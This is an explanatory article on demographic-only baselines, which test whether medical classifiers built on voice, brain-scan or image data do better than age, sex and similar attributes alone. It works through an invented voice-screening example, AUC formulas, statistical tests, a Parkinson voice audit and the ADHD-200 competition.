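# Demographic-only baselines: testing whether a classifier has learned its task or is reading age, sex and other personal attributes

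## What is a demographic-only baseline, and why run one?

A demographic-only baseline is a prediction model that uses only a person's age, sex or similar attributes. Researchers train it to predict the same outcome as a more elaborate model that uses brain scans, voice recordings, photographs or medical records, then compare the two scores. The comparison shows how much of the elaborate model's performance can be matched using demographics alone. Many examples come from medicine. The best-known early one is the 2011 ADHD-200 competition to diagnose attention deficit hyperactivity disorder from brain scans, in which an entry that did not use the scans had the highest accuracy.

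An invented case shows how that can happen. A company wants to detect a disease of old age from a short voice recording. It records 100 patients at a hospital and, for comparison, 100 healthy volunteers who answered a notice at a university. Ninety of the patients are over 60, but only 20 of the volunteers are. The company trains a neural network on the recordings and reports a good score. A much simpler rule, which calls everyone over 60 ill and everyone else healthy, correctly classifies 90 patients and 80 volunteers. That is 85% of the 200 people, without using the recordings. The rule would not be useful as a diagnostic tool, but it would look like one in a table of results next to the network.

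The age gap in this example is realistic. Shukla, Naliyatthaliyazchayil and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Confounding in Voice-Based Parkinson Disease Screening*, audited a public voice collection in which the people with Parkinson disease had a mean age of 72 and the controls a mean age of 45. The gap exists because the disease typically begins at around 60, and people who volunteer as controls for voice research tend to be younger. As people age, their pitch falls and small irregularities in their voices increase, whether or not they are ill, so a recording contains clues to age even if nobody enters a date of birth.

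### The basic terms

The network and the age rule are both classifiers, models that sort cases into categories, here "ill" and "healthy". The label is the correct category for each person, which the company takes from the hospital's diagnosis. A classifier's features are the information it receives about each person, which is sound frequencies for the network and age for the age rule. The network is the task-feature model because its features are the evidence that is supposed to indicate the label. A model that receives both the recording and the speaker's age is a combined model.

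A classifier can score well on the people it was fitted to by memorising them. Developers therefore fit it on one part of the data, the training set, and score it on different people, the test set. With only 200 people, a single split leaves few for testing, so developers usually use cross-validation. The company divides the 200 people into, say, five groups of 40, trains on four groups and tests on the fifth. It repeats this until each group has been the test set once, then averages the five scores.

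The simplest score is accuracy, the share of correct answers. It has to be compared with the chance level, the score of a model with no information. For accuracy, the chance level is the share of the largest class. In the company's sample that is 50%, but with 300 volunteers and 100 patients, a model that always answered "healthy" would be right 75% of the time. The chance level can be much higher. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* gives the example of a dataset with a million negative labels and ten positive ones, where a model that always answered "negative" would be right more than 99.99% of the time.

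Many studies therefore report the AUC, the area under the ROC curve. A classifier usually produces a number for each person, and someone must choose the threshold above which the number counts as "ill". The ROC curve plots, for every possible threshold, the share of patients the classifier correctly flags against the share of healthy people it wrongly flags. The area under it has a handy meaning, which Google's *Classification* states as the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Counting ties as half, the formula is:

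AUC = P(patient scores higher than volunteer) + ½ × P(they tie)

The age rule's AUC comes from comparing a randomly chosen patient with a randomly chosen volunteer. The probability that only the patient is over 60 is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. They tie if both are over 60 or neither is, which has probability 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26. Ties count as half, so the AUC is 0.72 + 0.13 = 0.85. Coin flips would give 0.5, whatever the mix of patients and volunteers, and a perfect model would give 1.

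Age is a confounder in this sample because it is associated with both the features and the label, and so can create a link between them other than the one the classifier is meant to learn. Old people sound different, and most old people in this sample are patients, so the recordings would predict the diagnosis even if the disease had no effect on the voice. *Predictive modelling using neuroimaging data in the presence of confounds* (Rao, Monteiro and Mourao-Miranda, 2017) defines a confound more narrowly, as a variable that affects the input data and whose association with the target in the sample differs from that in the population where the model will be applied. Under this definition, whether age is a confound depends on where the model will be used. A disease of old age is more common among old people, so age and diagnosis would be linked to some extent in the general public too. The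 company's recruitment exaggerates this link, and among the patients of a geriatric clinic it might almost vanish.

A shortcut is a decision rule that works on the available data because of an incidental association and fails when that association changes. In a clinic where every patient is over 60, the age rule classifies everyone as ill and its AUC drops to 0.5. A network that had learned only to recognise old voices would do little better. An ordinary test set doesn't reveal this, because a random split puts the same age gap into the training and test data. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, show this with a toy network that sorts pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the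 same layout but dropped to chance once the positions changed.

Age is also a protected attribute, a personal characteristic on which law or ethics restricts unequal treatment. British equality law lists nine, including age, sex, race and disability. A proxy is a feature that stands in for a protected attribute because the two are associated, as a rough, unsteady voice might stand in for age. A proxy can also be a combination of features. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) cites names on a résumé, which can reveal gender, and a person's browsing history, which can do so in aggregate. The company therefore cannot solve its problem by deleting the age column from its files, because the recordings still carry information about age.

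### Four scores to compare

The control compares four AUCs. Suppose the invented company's are 0.50 for chance, 0.85 for the demographic-only baseline, 0.88 for the task-feature model and 0.93 for the combined model.

| Comparison | Question | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic-only with chance | Does age predict the label in these data? | 0.85 against 0.50 |
| Task-feature with chance | Does the recording contain anything that predicts the label, age included? | 0.88 against 0.50 |
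| Task-feature with demographic-only | Does a voice recording do better than a date of birth? | 0.88 against 0.85 |
| Combined with demographic-only | Does the voice add anything once age is known? | 0.93 against 0.85 |
| Combined with task-feature | Does a stated age add anything to the voice? | 0.93 against 0.88 |

The sixth possible pair, combined with chance, is of little use, since either ingredient could account for the whole difference.

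If a company published only the 0.88, readers would likely compare it with 0.50, and the voice test would look excellent. But it is only 0.03 better than the demographic-only baseline of 0.85, which takes only a question to obtain. Leaving out this baseline is common in the field. Shukla and colleagues surveyed 13 published studies that used voice to detect Parkinson disease and found no demographic-only baseline in any of them.

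*How to remove or control confounds in predictive models* (Chyzhyk, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2022) describes several harms of confounded predictions in brain imaging, and the argument also applies to voices. A prediction driven by age can mislead, because readers will take it as evidence of a link between the disease and the voice. It can be useless, because the expensive measurement adds nothing to what a cheap one already provided. It may also become less accurate if the relation between the confounder and the features changes in new data.

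Comparing the combined model with the baseline is the most direct way to judge whether the voice is worth recording. Two models with nearly equal AUCs can misclassify different people, in which case combining their information should help. In the invented results, the AUC rises from 0.85 to 0.93, so the recordings seem to contain something besides age. The gain over the task-feature model is harder to interpret. A gain of zero could have meant that age was irrelevant to the diagnosis or that the network had already extracted age from the voice. The baseline's AUC of 0.85 would have counted against the first explanation, because it shows that age is relevant in this sample.

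The baseline measures how much demographic data can achieve alone, so it does not need to be a good diagnostic model. *Deep Learning Discrimination of Colorectal Cancer using Retinal Fundus Photographs* (2026) describes a model built on age and a record of vascular or heart disease to measure what those two variables could achieve, not to reach the best possible performance. In *Re-examining the robustness of voice features in predicting depression*, Pan, Flint and colleagues (2019) compared a model built on demographic data with one built on voice and one built on both. Language researchers use a related method, in which models receive only part of a text.

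### Validity and fairness

People run this control to check whether the model has learned the task, which is a question of validity, and whether it bases its predictions on the group people belong to, which is a question of fairness. The two are easy to confuse, and in the voice test both problems occur together. If the network relies on age, it has not learned to detect the disease, and healthy old people get most of the false alarms while younger patients go undiagnosed.

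Using a personal attribute can raise a fairness problem without a validity problem. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, uses the example of a parole board that wants to predict which prisoners will be reconvicted within five years. Suppose men are reconvicted more often than women, both in the board's records and in every prison where it later applies the model. A model that uses sex will then predict better, including on new data, so it has no validity problem of the kind a shortcut creates. But a man will have a worse chance of parole than a woman with an identical file, because of what other men did. Many people would call that unfair even if it made the predictions more accurate.

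A classifier can also treat demographic groups alike without having learned its task. If the voice company recruits volunteers of the same ages and sexes as its patients, but records the patients in an echoing clinic and the volunteers at home, a network may learn to detect the echo. It could then treat men and women, old and young, exactly alike while having learned nothing about the disease. Geirhos and colleagues describe a real network, trained to find pneumonia on chest X-rays, that had learned to recognise which hospital system an image came from, for instance by a metal token visible on the scan.

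"Fairness" can mean more than one thing. In the parole example, the complaint is that people who are otherwise alike are treated differently. In *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022) use "fairness" to mean that a model should perform equally well for each group. Their classifier for skin conditions failed that standard because it missed acne more often in older patients, but they found no sign that reliance on age was the cause. They also point out that medicine sometimes has good reason to use a protected attribute. Breast cancer is more common in women, and a model that ignored sex might diagnose it less well. The danger is that a model relies on sex so heavily that it misses the disease in a man.

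For validity, a high baseline score therefore means that the task-feature model's score is weak evidence that it has learned the task. For fairness, it means that group membership predicts the outcome in these data, so a model trained only for accuracy could improve its score by inferring group membership from other features. The baseline score cannot show whether using the attribute would be wrong, which depends on the decision at stake and on the law.

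### Available and used

The demographic-only baseline is a separate model that uses nothing from the voice company's network. Its score of 0.85 measures how well age predicts the disease among the 200 people. A network might reach 0.88 on the recordings by picking up the roughness of old voices or a tremor that the disease produces at any age, and the baseline would score 0.85 in either case.

The network can be taking a shortcut through age only if age predicts the label, the recording contains information about age, and the network's output depends on that information. The baseline measures only the first of these, the link between age and label. *Shortcut or Overlap?* (2026) writes this condition as p(y | a, s) ≠ p(y), where y is the label, a is age and s is sex, meaning that knowing age and sex changes the probability of the disease. In the invented sample, leaving sex aside, the probability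 of being a patient is 0.50 overall, 0.82 for those over 60 and 0.11 for everyone else. The condition holds by a wide margin, so the shortcut is possible, but this doesn't show that the network uses it.

A voice recording largely reveals the speaker's age. In *VoxKnesset*, Marmor, Zulti and colleagues (2026) estimated the ages of Israeli members of parliament from ten-second segments of speech with an average error of 6.3 years. Tschantz uses the term "capacity" for how accurately a proxy can recreate the attribute it stands in for. He distinguishes this from "proxy use", which requires that the proxy help cause the model's output. In his lending example, a zip code is a proxy for race if the two are statistically associated, but a credit-scoring model uses it as a proxy only if the zip code helps determine the model's output.

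Researchers say a model encodes an attribute, such as age, when they can recover it from the model's internal features. Brown and colleagues warn that encoding does not prove that the model uses the attribute either, because a network may pick up age while learning to process voices and its diagnosis may still not depend on it.

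## How is the baseline built, and how is it compared?

Building a demographic-only baseline requires only a table listing each person's age, sex and label. Shukla and colleagues used logistic regression, which multiplies each attribute by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability of disease. Their audit grew out of a 2025 training event where participants with no experience of voice research spotted the age problem within hours. It is harder to decide which attributes to include and how to compare the baseline fairly with the task-feature model.

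### Choosing the attributes

Baselines usually start with age and sex, because most studies record them and neither is a result of the illness. Researchers could add race, education, income, IQ or the hospital where each person was seen. A baseline with enough attributes can match almost any task-feature model, but each added attribute changes what a high score means.

Recording site belongs in a baseline of its own, because if a single baseline contains both site and age, a reader can't tell which of them produced the score. In the voice data, 62 of the 106 people with Parkinson disease came from Canada, while all 147 controls came from the United States. A model that used only the country would have an AUC of about 0.79, because the 58% of patients who are Canadian would rank above every control and the rest would tie with the controls. That score reflects how the team recruited, and the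 model would not help a clinic in Toronto, where patients and healthy visitors alike are Canadian. Age is different, because Parkinson disease really is more common among older people.

IQ raises another problem because it is a test result, and in a study of dementia a low score may be a consequence of the disease. A baseline that includes IQ can usefully show that a simple test predicts the label, but it no longer shows that group membership does. The voice dataset also contains scores on the Montreal Cognitive Assessment, a short screening test for dementia, and the Hoehn-Yahr stage, which grades the severity of Parkinson disease. A baseline that included the stage would be pointless, since only people with Parkinson disease are assigned a stage.

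Education and income fall in between. Most people finish their education decades before a disease of old age begins, so education can't be a symptom, but it may affect how fluently someone reads a passage aloud. Income can fall because a person became ill and stopped working. It is safest to report age and sex first, then add other attributes one at a time, so readers can see which ones raise the score.

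### Fitting it on equal terms

Both models should be scored on the same people. Age or sex was missing for one person in the Parkinson sample and one in the dementia sample, so Shukla and colleagues ran the baseline on the remaining 252 and 220 people. Dropping people is riskier when many values are missing, especially if one group is missing more of them than the other. Suppose 30 of the voice company's volunteers skipped the age question, while the hospital had a birth date for every patient. A model that received "unknown" as a possible age would learn to classify people of unknown age as healthy. The company could replace the missing ages with the median age of the training set, or report results with and without those 30 people.

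Missing recordings can similarly distort a network's score. Not all participants in the voice dataset completed every speaking task. If older or sicker people tend to skip the demanding tasks, the score may partly reflect which tasks are missing.

The baseline should also use the same cross-validation folds as the task-feature model, because some folds are easier than others. All recordings of one person must stay in one fold. Otherwise a network can match a voice to one in its training data and output the diagnosis that went with it.

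A comparison can favor one model even when both use the same folds. A neural network trains in many passes over the data, and its developers must decide when to stop. Shukla and colleagues kept the version of each network that performed best on the held-out fold, then reported its performance on that same fold. They acknowledge that this inflates the network's score. The logistic regression had no such advantage, so the result is more convincing if the baseline still matches the network, and a narrow win for the network is weaker evidence.

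The network and the baseline must also be compared on the same metric. The network may produce several scores per person, one for each recording, whereas the baseline produces one. The audit averaged the network's probabilities over each person's recordings, so that everyone counted once in both AUCs. If a study reports accuracy, the researchers should choose both models' thresholds by the same procedure.

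Finally, the baseline has to be flexible enough to capture how risk varies with personal attributes. Logistic regression with a single weight for age can only predict a risk that keeps rising or keeps falling with age. This doesn't harm the AUC if the true risk also moves steadily in one direction, because the AUC depends only on the order of people's scores, but it can if the risk changes direction. If a condition affects people of about 20 and about 70, and the study's controls are all about 45, age separates the groups perfectly. Yet a single weight would give an AUC of about 0.5, and the researchers would wrongly conclude that age didn't matter. Adding a squared term for age or dividing people into age bands would solve this. Decision trees, which sort people by a series of yes-or-no questions, can also capture combinations of age and sex, such as a disease that affects young women and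 old men.

In small samples, a flexible model can fit noise. Even adding sex to age lowered the baseline's AUC for Parkinson disease from 0.875 to 0.869. Researchers can try a simple and a flexible baseline and choose between them by cross-validation within the training set.

### Estimating a baseline that nobody ran

When a study has no baseline, a reader can often estimate one from its table of participants. The table needs to give each group's mean age and standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely ages vary around the mean.

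The estimate uses the fact that AUC is the probability of ranking a random case above a random control, which *Some proofs on ROC curves* derives from the definition of the curve. If a baseline ranks people by age, with the oldest as the most likely cases, its AUC is therefore the probability that a random case is older than a random control.

Suppose the ages in each group follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The cases have mean m₁ and standard deviation s₁, and the controls have m₀ and s₀. If someone repeatedly picks one case and one control and subtracts the control's age from the case's, the differences also follow a normal distribution. Their mean is m₁ − m₀. Because the two picks are independent, the squared standard deviations add up, so the standard deviation of the differences is √(s₁² + s₀²). The case is older whenever the difference is above zero, which gives:

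AUC = Φ((m₁ − m₀) / √(s₁² + s₀²))

Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a point z standard deviations above its mean. Any spreadsheet program can calculate it.

In the full Parkinson sample, the cases had a mean age of 72.3 (SD 8.7) and the controls 44.8 (SD 19.3). Dividing the 27.5-year difference in means by √(8.7² + 19.3²), or 21.2, gives 1.30. The predicted AUC is therefore Φ(1.30) = 0.90, and the baseline's measured AUC was 0.875. Shukla and colleagues also published ages and age-only scores for two narrower age ranges and for dementia, so the prediction can be checked three more times.

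| Sample | Age of cases, mean (SD) | Age of controls, mean (SD) | Estimated AUC | Measured AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parkinson, all ages | 72.3 (8.7) | 44.8 (19.3) | 0.90 | 0.875 |
| Parkinson, 55 to 85 | 73.0 (7.1) | 68.9 (7.2) | 0.66 | 0.655 |
| Parkinson, 60 to 80 | 71.4 (5.8) | 70.0 (6.5) | 0.56 | 0.568 |
| Dementia, all ages | 74.9 (7.6) | 44.7 (19.3) | 0.93 | 0.905 |

The estimates are within 0.03 of the measured values and are closest in the narrow age ranges. The two full samples share the same controls, whose ages can't have been normally distributed, because a normal distribution with a mean of 44.8 and a standard deviation of 19.3 would put 8% of people under 18 and 1% below age zero.

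For an attribute with two values, such as sex, the calculation is simpler. If p₁ is the share of men among the cases and p₀ the share among the controls, the AUC is 0.5 + (p₁ − p₀)/2. The Parkinson group was 56.6% male and the control group 47.6%, so the formula gives 0.545, and the measured AUC was 0.543.

In a 2021 paper, Rahman and colleagues described a web-based speech test whose model had an AUC of 0.753 for Parkinson disease. Shukla and colleagues quote mean ages of 65.9 for the patients and 58.0 for the controls, without standard deviations. If the standard deviation was 8 years in both groups, the formula gives an AUC of 0.76 for age alone, and if it was 12 years, 0.68. A rule based on age could have come close to the speech model, but only the original data can show whether it did.

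Some papers give a median and an interquartile range, the span of the middle half of the ages. Dividing that span by 1.35 gives an approximate standard deviation if the ages are roughly normal. *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers* (Chen, Samuelson and colleagues, 2013) gives a more general formula for several attributes at once. If the attributes are normal, unrelated to one another and equally spread in both groups, the best possible AUC for a weighted sum of them is Φ(√(D/2)), where D is the sum of the squared differences in means, each measured in standard deviations. An age gap of one standard deviation gives an AUC of 0.76, and adding a half-standard-deviation gap in years of schooling raises this only to 0.79.

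### Testing the difference

A task-feature model may beat the baseline merely because of who happened to be in the test set. The DeLong test is the usual check. For each patient, it computes the share of controls whom a model ranks lower, and for each control, the share of patients whom the model ranks higher. The average share is the AUC, and the scatter of the shares indicates how much the AUC would vary from one sample of people to another. Because both models score the same people, the test can also measure how far their rankings err together. It then calculates:

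z = (AUC₁ − AUC₀) / √(v₁ + v₀ − 2c)

The v terms are the variances (squared standard errors) of the two AUCs, and c is their covariance, which is large if the models tend to misrank the same people. A z above 1.96 or below −1.96 corresponds to p < 0.05, meaning that if the models were equally good, fewer than 5% of samples would produce a difference this large.

The invented voice company's network had an AUC of 0.88, and age alone had an AUC of 0.85. With 100 patients and 100 volunteers, each AUC has a standard error of roughly 0.025. If the correlation between the two AUCs is 0.5, the standard error of the difference is also 0.025, and z is 0.03/0.025 = 1.2. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.02 to 0.08, so the company can't claim that its network is better than age alone or that the two are equal. With four times as many people, the standard error would halve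 and the same difference would be significant.

The bootstrap is an alternative that works for any metric. Researchers draw a new sample of the same size from the test set, with some people appearing more than once and others not at all, and calculate both models' scores on it. After a few thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the differences between the two scores form a confidence interval. The same method works for a single score. For the 129 people aged 60 to 80 in the Parkinson sample, the interval for the age-only AUC ran from 0.458 to 0.667, so a moderate age effect remained possible even within this narrow age range.

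Cross-validation causes a problem for the DeLong test. Chen and colleagues point out that the test is meant for two fixed models and a set of test cases that played no part in training. Five-fold cross-validation produces five versions of each model, and each person's data is used to test one version and train the other four. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, measured the effect using pairs of models designed to be equally good. They made two copies of a dataset, scrambled the same fraction of labels independently in each, and trained the same algorithm on both. A sound test should give a significant result in 5% of such trials. The DeLong test did so in 21% of trials with ten-fold cross-validation, and in 77% when the team repeated the cross-validation 30 times.

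Zeng and colleagues examined 210 studies in leading journals that compared models fold by fold, and found that 204 used tests that wrongly treated the folds as independent. They propose replacing these tests with the SHARP test, which reorganises cross-validation to produce pairs of independent results. Researchers can use these pairs to estimate the variance that standard cross-validation hides. Shukla and colleagues applied the DeLong test to cross-validated predictions, so their p-values may be too small. This matters most where they report a significant advantage for the network. A separate test set would avoid the problem.

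### The combined model

Researchers can build a combined model by feeding age and sex into the network along with the recording or image, but it is easier to train the network first and add the attributes afterwards. Shukla and colleagues averaged the probabilities from the network and the baseline. A logistic regression on the network's output, age and sex instead estimates the weights from the data. Researchers should fit this regression on people the network has not trained on. A network looks more reliable on its training cases than it is, so a regression fitted on those cases would give age too little weight.

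Statisticians disagree about how to test whether the combined model beats the baseline. The two models are nested, meaning that the combined model contains everything in the baseline. *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers* warns that comparing the AUCs of nested models has serious validity problems. It recommends testing the weight of the new variable in the regression, for instance with a likelihood ratio test, which measures how much better the larger model fits the data. Chen and colleagues reply that simulations used to discredit AUC comparisons had misused the DeLong test by scoring models on their own training data. They also found that, with 90 people and 15 existing variables, the likelihood ratio test gave a significant result for a useless sixteenth variable in 10% of trials instead of the intended 5%, although the excess nearly vanished in large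 samples. This should be a smaller concern for a model with two demographic attributes and one network score.

Comparing the combined model with the task-feature model shows whether age and sex add anything to the task features. Rhee, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning-based prediction of cervical canal stenosis from mid-sagittal T2-weighted MRI*, ran this comparison for a narrowing of the spinal canal in the neck. They trained four networks on scans from 6,880 patients and tested them on 765 others. A logistic regression on the four networks' outputs had an AUC of 0.95, and the AUC stayed at 0.95 when they added age, sex or both.

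The explanation is unlikely to be that age and sex are irrelevant to the condition. The study has no demographic-only baseline, but its published mean ages were 60.0 (SD 12.7) for patients with stenosis and 50.6 (SD 15.7) for those without it, which gives an estimated AUC of 0.68 for age alone. The group with stenosis was also 57.4% male, against 40.7% for the others, which gives an estimated AUC of 0.58 for sex alone.

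The networks may instead have picked up age and sex from the images, since spines change visibly with age. A simpler explanation is that the images already contained nearly everything that determined the label, because a spine specialist graded each patient's stenosis from the same kind of MRI scan. A network that can detect how tightly the canal squeezes the spinal cord gains little from the patient's age. Age might have helped if the label had been the patient's symptoms or the need for surgery a year later. An unchanged AUC therefore does not show whether the networks used age.

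### What studies and guidelines report

Readers can estimate a missing baseline only if a study describes its cases and controls separately. Of the 13 voice studies of Parkinson disease that Shukla and colleagues surveyed, all of them without a demographic-only baseline, seven reported the ages of both groups. None deliberately tested its model within a restricted age range. The survey's authors propose three minimum requirements for future voice studies:

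1. Report the age distribution of cases and controls.
2. Train and test a demographic-only baseline on the same cross-validation splits.
3. Report performance within a restricted age range alongside the result for the full sample.

They add that TRIPOD+AI, the main reporting guideline for medical prediction models, already recommends assessing demographic factors, which is true only in a loose sense. The 27-item checklist in *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) requires authors to explain how they handled missing data, describe their participants' demographics and report performance for key subgroups. It does not require a demographic-only baseline. Authors must describe participants overall and for each data source, but the item does not mention describing cases and controls separately, so they could follow the checklist and still omit the figures that the AUC formula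 needs.

The item on subgroups comes closest to the third proposal, since calculating an AUC only for people aged 60 to 80 limits how much age can contribute to it. But authors could satisfy the item by reporting separate results for men and women, without splitting them by age. Collins and colleagues state that their guidance concerns reporting and does not prescribe how to develop or evaluate a model.

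Reviewers can judge a study's quality with a companion tool, *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025), which has 34 questions. Several are relevant to the steps above, including whether the study's design was appropriate, whether its participants were representative and whether the developers handled continuous variables such as age properly. None is about a demographic-only baseline, so a reviewer could mark down the voice company for recruiting patients at a hospital and volunteers at a university, but would have to work out separately how well age alone predicts the diagnosis.

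## What does it mean when the baseline does as well as the task model?

In the summer of 2011, research teams in the ADHD-200 Global Competition tried to diagnose attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) from brain scans. Eight research sites in the United States, China and the Netherlands had pooled data on 973 children and adolescents. Each participant had a structural brain scan and a resting-state functional MRI scan, which tracks brain activity while a person lies still without a task. The data also included age, sex, handedness and, for most participants, IQ. Teams received the diagnoses of 776 participants for training and had to classify the other 197 as healthy, as having combined-type ADHD (inattentive and hyperactive) or as having inattentive-type ADHD.

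A correct answer earned one point, and a diagnosis of ADHD with the wrong type earned half a point. After two exclusions from the test set, a perfect score was 195. Of the 21 teams that entered, one from the University of Alberta did best, with 124 points and 62.52% accuracy, ahead of Johns Hopkins University with 119 points and 60.51%. The Alberta team's entry was a logistic regression on scanning site, sex, age, handedness and three IQ scores, and it did not use the scans. The organisers objected that this went against the intent of the competition, and Johns Hopkins became the official winner, as Yarkoni reported in *brain-based prediction of ADHD* (2011).

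The Alberta entry began as a control. *ADHD-200 Global Competition* (Brown, Sidhu and colleagues, 2012) describes dozens of attempts to diagnose ADHD from the functional scans. Each scan contained about 70 million numbers, too many for a few hundred participants, so the team condensed them, for instance by averaging the signal at each point in the brain over time. In cross-validation on 668 training participants, the best scan-based model had an accuracy of 66.0%, compared with 69.0% for the best model without scans and 64.2% for always answering "healthy". Some scan-based models classified their training participants perfectly but did no better than chance on new ones.

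The two leading entries were about four people apart. Even if they had agreed on everyone else, luck alone would make all four favour the same entry one time in eight, so the result is a tie and doesn't show that personal details beat scans. Both scores were low. In *Insights into multimodal imaging classification of ADHD*, Colby, Rudie and colleagues (2012) calculated that answering "healthy" for every test participant would have been right 55% of the time and earned 108 points, beating about half of the scan-based entries. Their own entry, from UCLA and Yale, came fourth with 110.5. The organisers had put chance at 39%, the accuracy expected from tossing one coin to decide whether someone had ADHD and another to decide which type.

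### Which attributes could carry the score

The organisers later released the diagnoses of 171 test participants, all except the 26 from Brown University. Brown, Sidhu and colleagues list their characteristics:

| Test participants | Healthy (94) | Combined type (51) | Inattentive type (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boys | 48.9% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| Mean age | 12.0 | 11.5 | 12.1 |
| Right-handed | 93.6% | 92.2% | 100% |
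| Mean full-scale IQ | 114.6 | 107.0 | 106.1 |
| Scanned in New York | 12.8% | 43.1% | 26.9% |
| Scanned in Beijing | 28.7% | 19.6% | 53.8% |

Sex alone provides much of the baseline's gain over answering "healthy" for everyone. If all types of ADHD count as one diagnosis, a rule that labels every boy as having ADHD and every girl as healthy is right for 108 of the 171, or 63.2%. Answering "healthy" throughout gives 55.0%, and Brown, Sidhu and colleagues reached 65.5% and 69.0% with two models that used all the personal characteristics.

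IQ also helps tell the combined type from healthy participants, with an AUC of about 0.65 when estimated from the means and standard deviations. When Colby and colleagues ranked IQ alongside thousands of functional brain measures, it repeatedly came out near the top. They found that age didn't help, which fits the nearly equal mean ages in the table.

In the training data, all 89 participants from Pittsburgh and all 61 from Washington University in St. Louis were healthy, so a model could classify nearly a fifth of the training set correctly from site alone. This inflated cross-validation scores, but it can explain little of the competition result, because Washington University supplied no test participants and four of Pittsburgh's nine had ADHD.

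Other differences between sites were more useful, especially in combination with sex. In the training data, 93 of 140 boys scanned in New York had ADHD, compared with only 7 of 52 girls scanned in Beijing. By the counts that Colby and colleagues published, labelling boys from New York, Oregon and the Dutch site "combined type" and everyone else "healthy" would be correct for 67% of the training participants. Labelling everyone "healthy" would be correct for 64%. The Alberta team's logistic regression reached 68.7% in cross-validation on a slightly smaller set.

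Neither IQ nor site is strictly a demographic attribute, and ADHD itself may lower IQ scores. A commenter on Yarkoni's post, who wrote as one of the organisers, attributed the lower scores of children with ADHD to slow and inconsistent answers on timed tasks. The 62.52% therefore shows what easily collected information could achieve in these data. It is not the score of age and sex alone, and no team entered a model that used only those two.

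The UCLA and Yale team had expected this result. Before the deadline, it trained a model on age, sex, site and IQ and predicted that such an entry would earn 65% of the available points, or about 127. The team still used the scans, partly because it suspected that the demographic differences were artifacts of how each site had designed its study and that brain measures would generalise better.

### Did the scans add anything?

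In a comment that Yarkoni reprinted in *more on the ADHD-200 competition results* (2011), the brain-imaging researcher Russ Poldrack pointed out that any successful scan-based model could have been picking up traces of age, sex or IQ in the brain rather than anything about ADHD. Yarkoni thought this plausible, since all three have well-studied correlates in the brain, but still expected the scans to add some information, possibly a lot. Another commenter, Sanjay Srivastava, asked whether the scan-based and demographic predictions would each contribute something of their own if both went into one regression. That amounts to comparing a combined model with the baseline.

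The UCLA and Yale entry combined brain scans with demographics and scored below the Alberta baseline. This is weak evidence against the scans' usefulness, because several weak scan-based classifiers could outvote a better demographic one. The team trained a separate classifier on each type of brain measure, plus one on demographics and one on the best features of all types, then combined their predictions by vote. But putting thousands of brain measures into a single model would have risked fitting noise.

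A brain difference can also be real but useless for diagnosis. Brown, Sidhu and colleagues found that patients and controls differed on average in the default mode network, a set of brain regions active at rest, but the two groups' values overlapped heavily. They agreed with a group of researchers called SMART, which had argued that a measure can be biologically relevant even if it can't be used to diagnose individuals.

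One reader of Yarkoni's blog proposed checking Poldrack's explanation by looking at the sex of the children the scan-based models misclassified. If the models had mostly been recognising sex, their false alarms should be concentrated among boys and their missed cases among girls. The commenter who wrote as an organiser suggested treating sex and IQ as confounders, much as laboratories apply different norms for men's and women's blood counts. These attributes would also be less informative in a clinic, where a doctor has to choose among many disorders, than in a contest with only patients and healthy controls.

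Diagnosing ADHD from brain scans was still a research project in 2025 and 2026, and researchers were still using the competition's data. *Artificial Intelligence, Machine Learning, and Deep Learning Approaches for Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder Diagnosis*, the plan for a review, counts ADHD-200 among the most widely available benchmarks. *Multimodal Machine Learning Approaches to Detect Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder (ADHD)*, a review of work from 2015 to 2026, calls the obstacles to clinical use unclear. Other brain measures have also given modest results. *Machine learning approaches to uncover the neural mechanisms of motivated behaviour* (2026) reports AUCs of about 0.6 at best for adult ADHD, using electrical activity recorded from the scalp at rest.

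An existing baseline also applies to new models tested on the same participants. *Local Temporal Feature Enhanced Transformer with ROI-rank Based Masking* (2025) tests a neural network on the 171 labelled participants from the competition's test set. The baseline scores for separating ADHD from healthy participants in that set are 63.2% using sex alone and 69.0% using all the personal characteristics. *A Brain-to-Population Graph Learning Framework for Diagnosing Brain Disorders* (2025) instead adds the labelled test participants to the rest of the data, so a fair comparison would require a new baseline on the same pooled sample. Including IQ in that baseline would require care because many participants' IQ scores are missing.

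### Age against voice

Shukla and colleagues found a similar tie in their voice data and then tested what caused it. They used the Bridge2AI Voice Dataset, a public collection from 833 people at five clinical sites in the United States and Canada. Their network had 86.4 million adjustable parameters and had already been trained on two million clips of everyday sounds. They trained it further on recordings of eight tasks, such as holding a vowel, reading a passage aloud and retelling a story.

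For Parkinson disease, the network's AUC was 0.843, against 0.875 for age alone. For dementia, it was 0.895 against 0.905. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the 95% confidence interval for the Parkinson difference ran from 0.088 in favor of age to 0.032 in favor of the network. The two results aren't independent, because both use the same young control group.

Shukla and colleagues then scored the Parkinson network on groups in which age was less informative:

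| People scored | Number | Age alone | Voice network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 252 | 0.875 | 0.843 |
| Aged 55 to 85 | 151 | 0.655 | 0.805 |
| Aged 60 to 80 | 129 | 0.568 | 0.787 |
| Aged 60 to 80, network retrained on this group | 129 | 0.555 | 0.798 |
| US participants, all ages | 191 | not reported | 0.779 |
| US participants aged 60 to 80 | 84 | not reported | 0.726 |
| 28 matched pairs from those 84 | 56 | 0.504 | 0.760 |

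Among people aged 60 to 80, the age-only baseline did little better than chance, while the network's score fell by only 0.056. The network's advantage over the baseline was now statistically significant (p = 0.001). If the network had only learned to recognise old voices, its score would have fallen along with the baseline's, so it was using something else.

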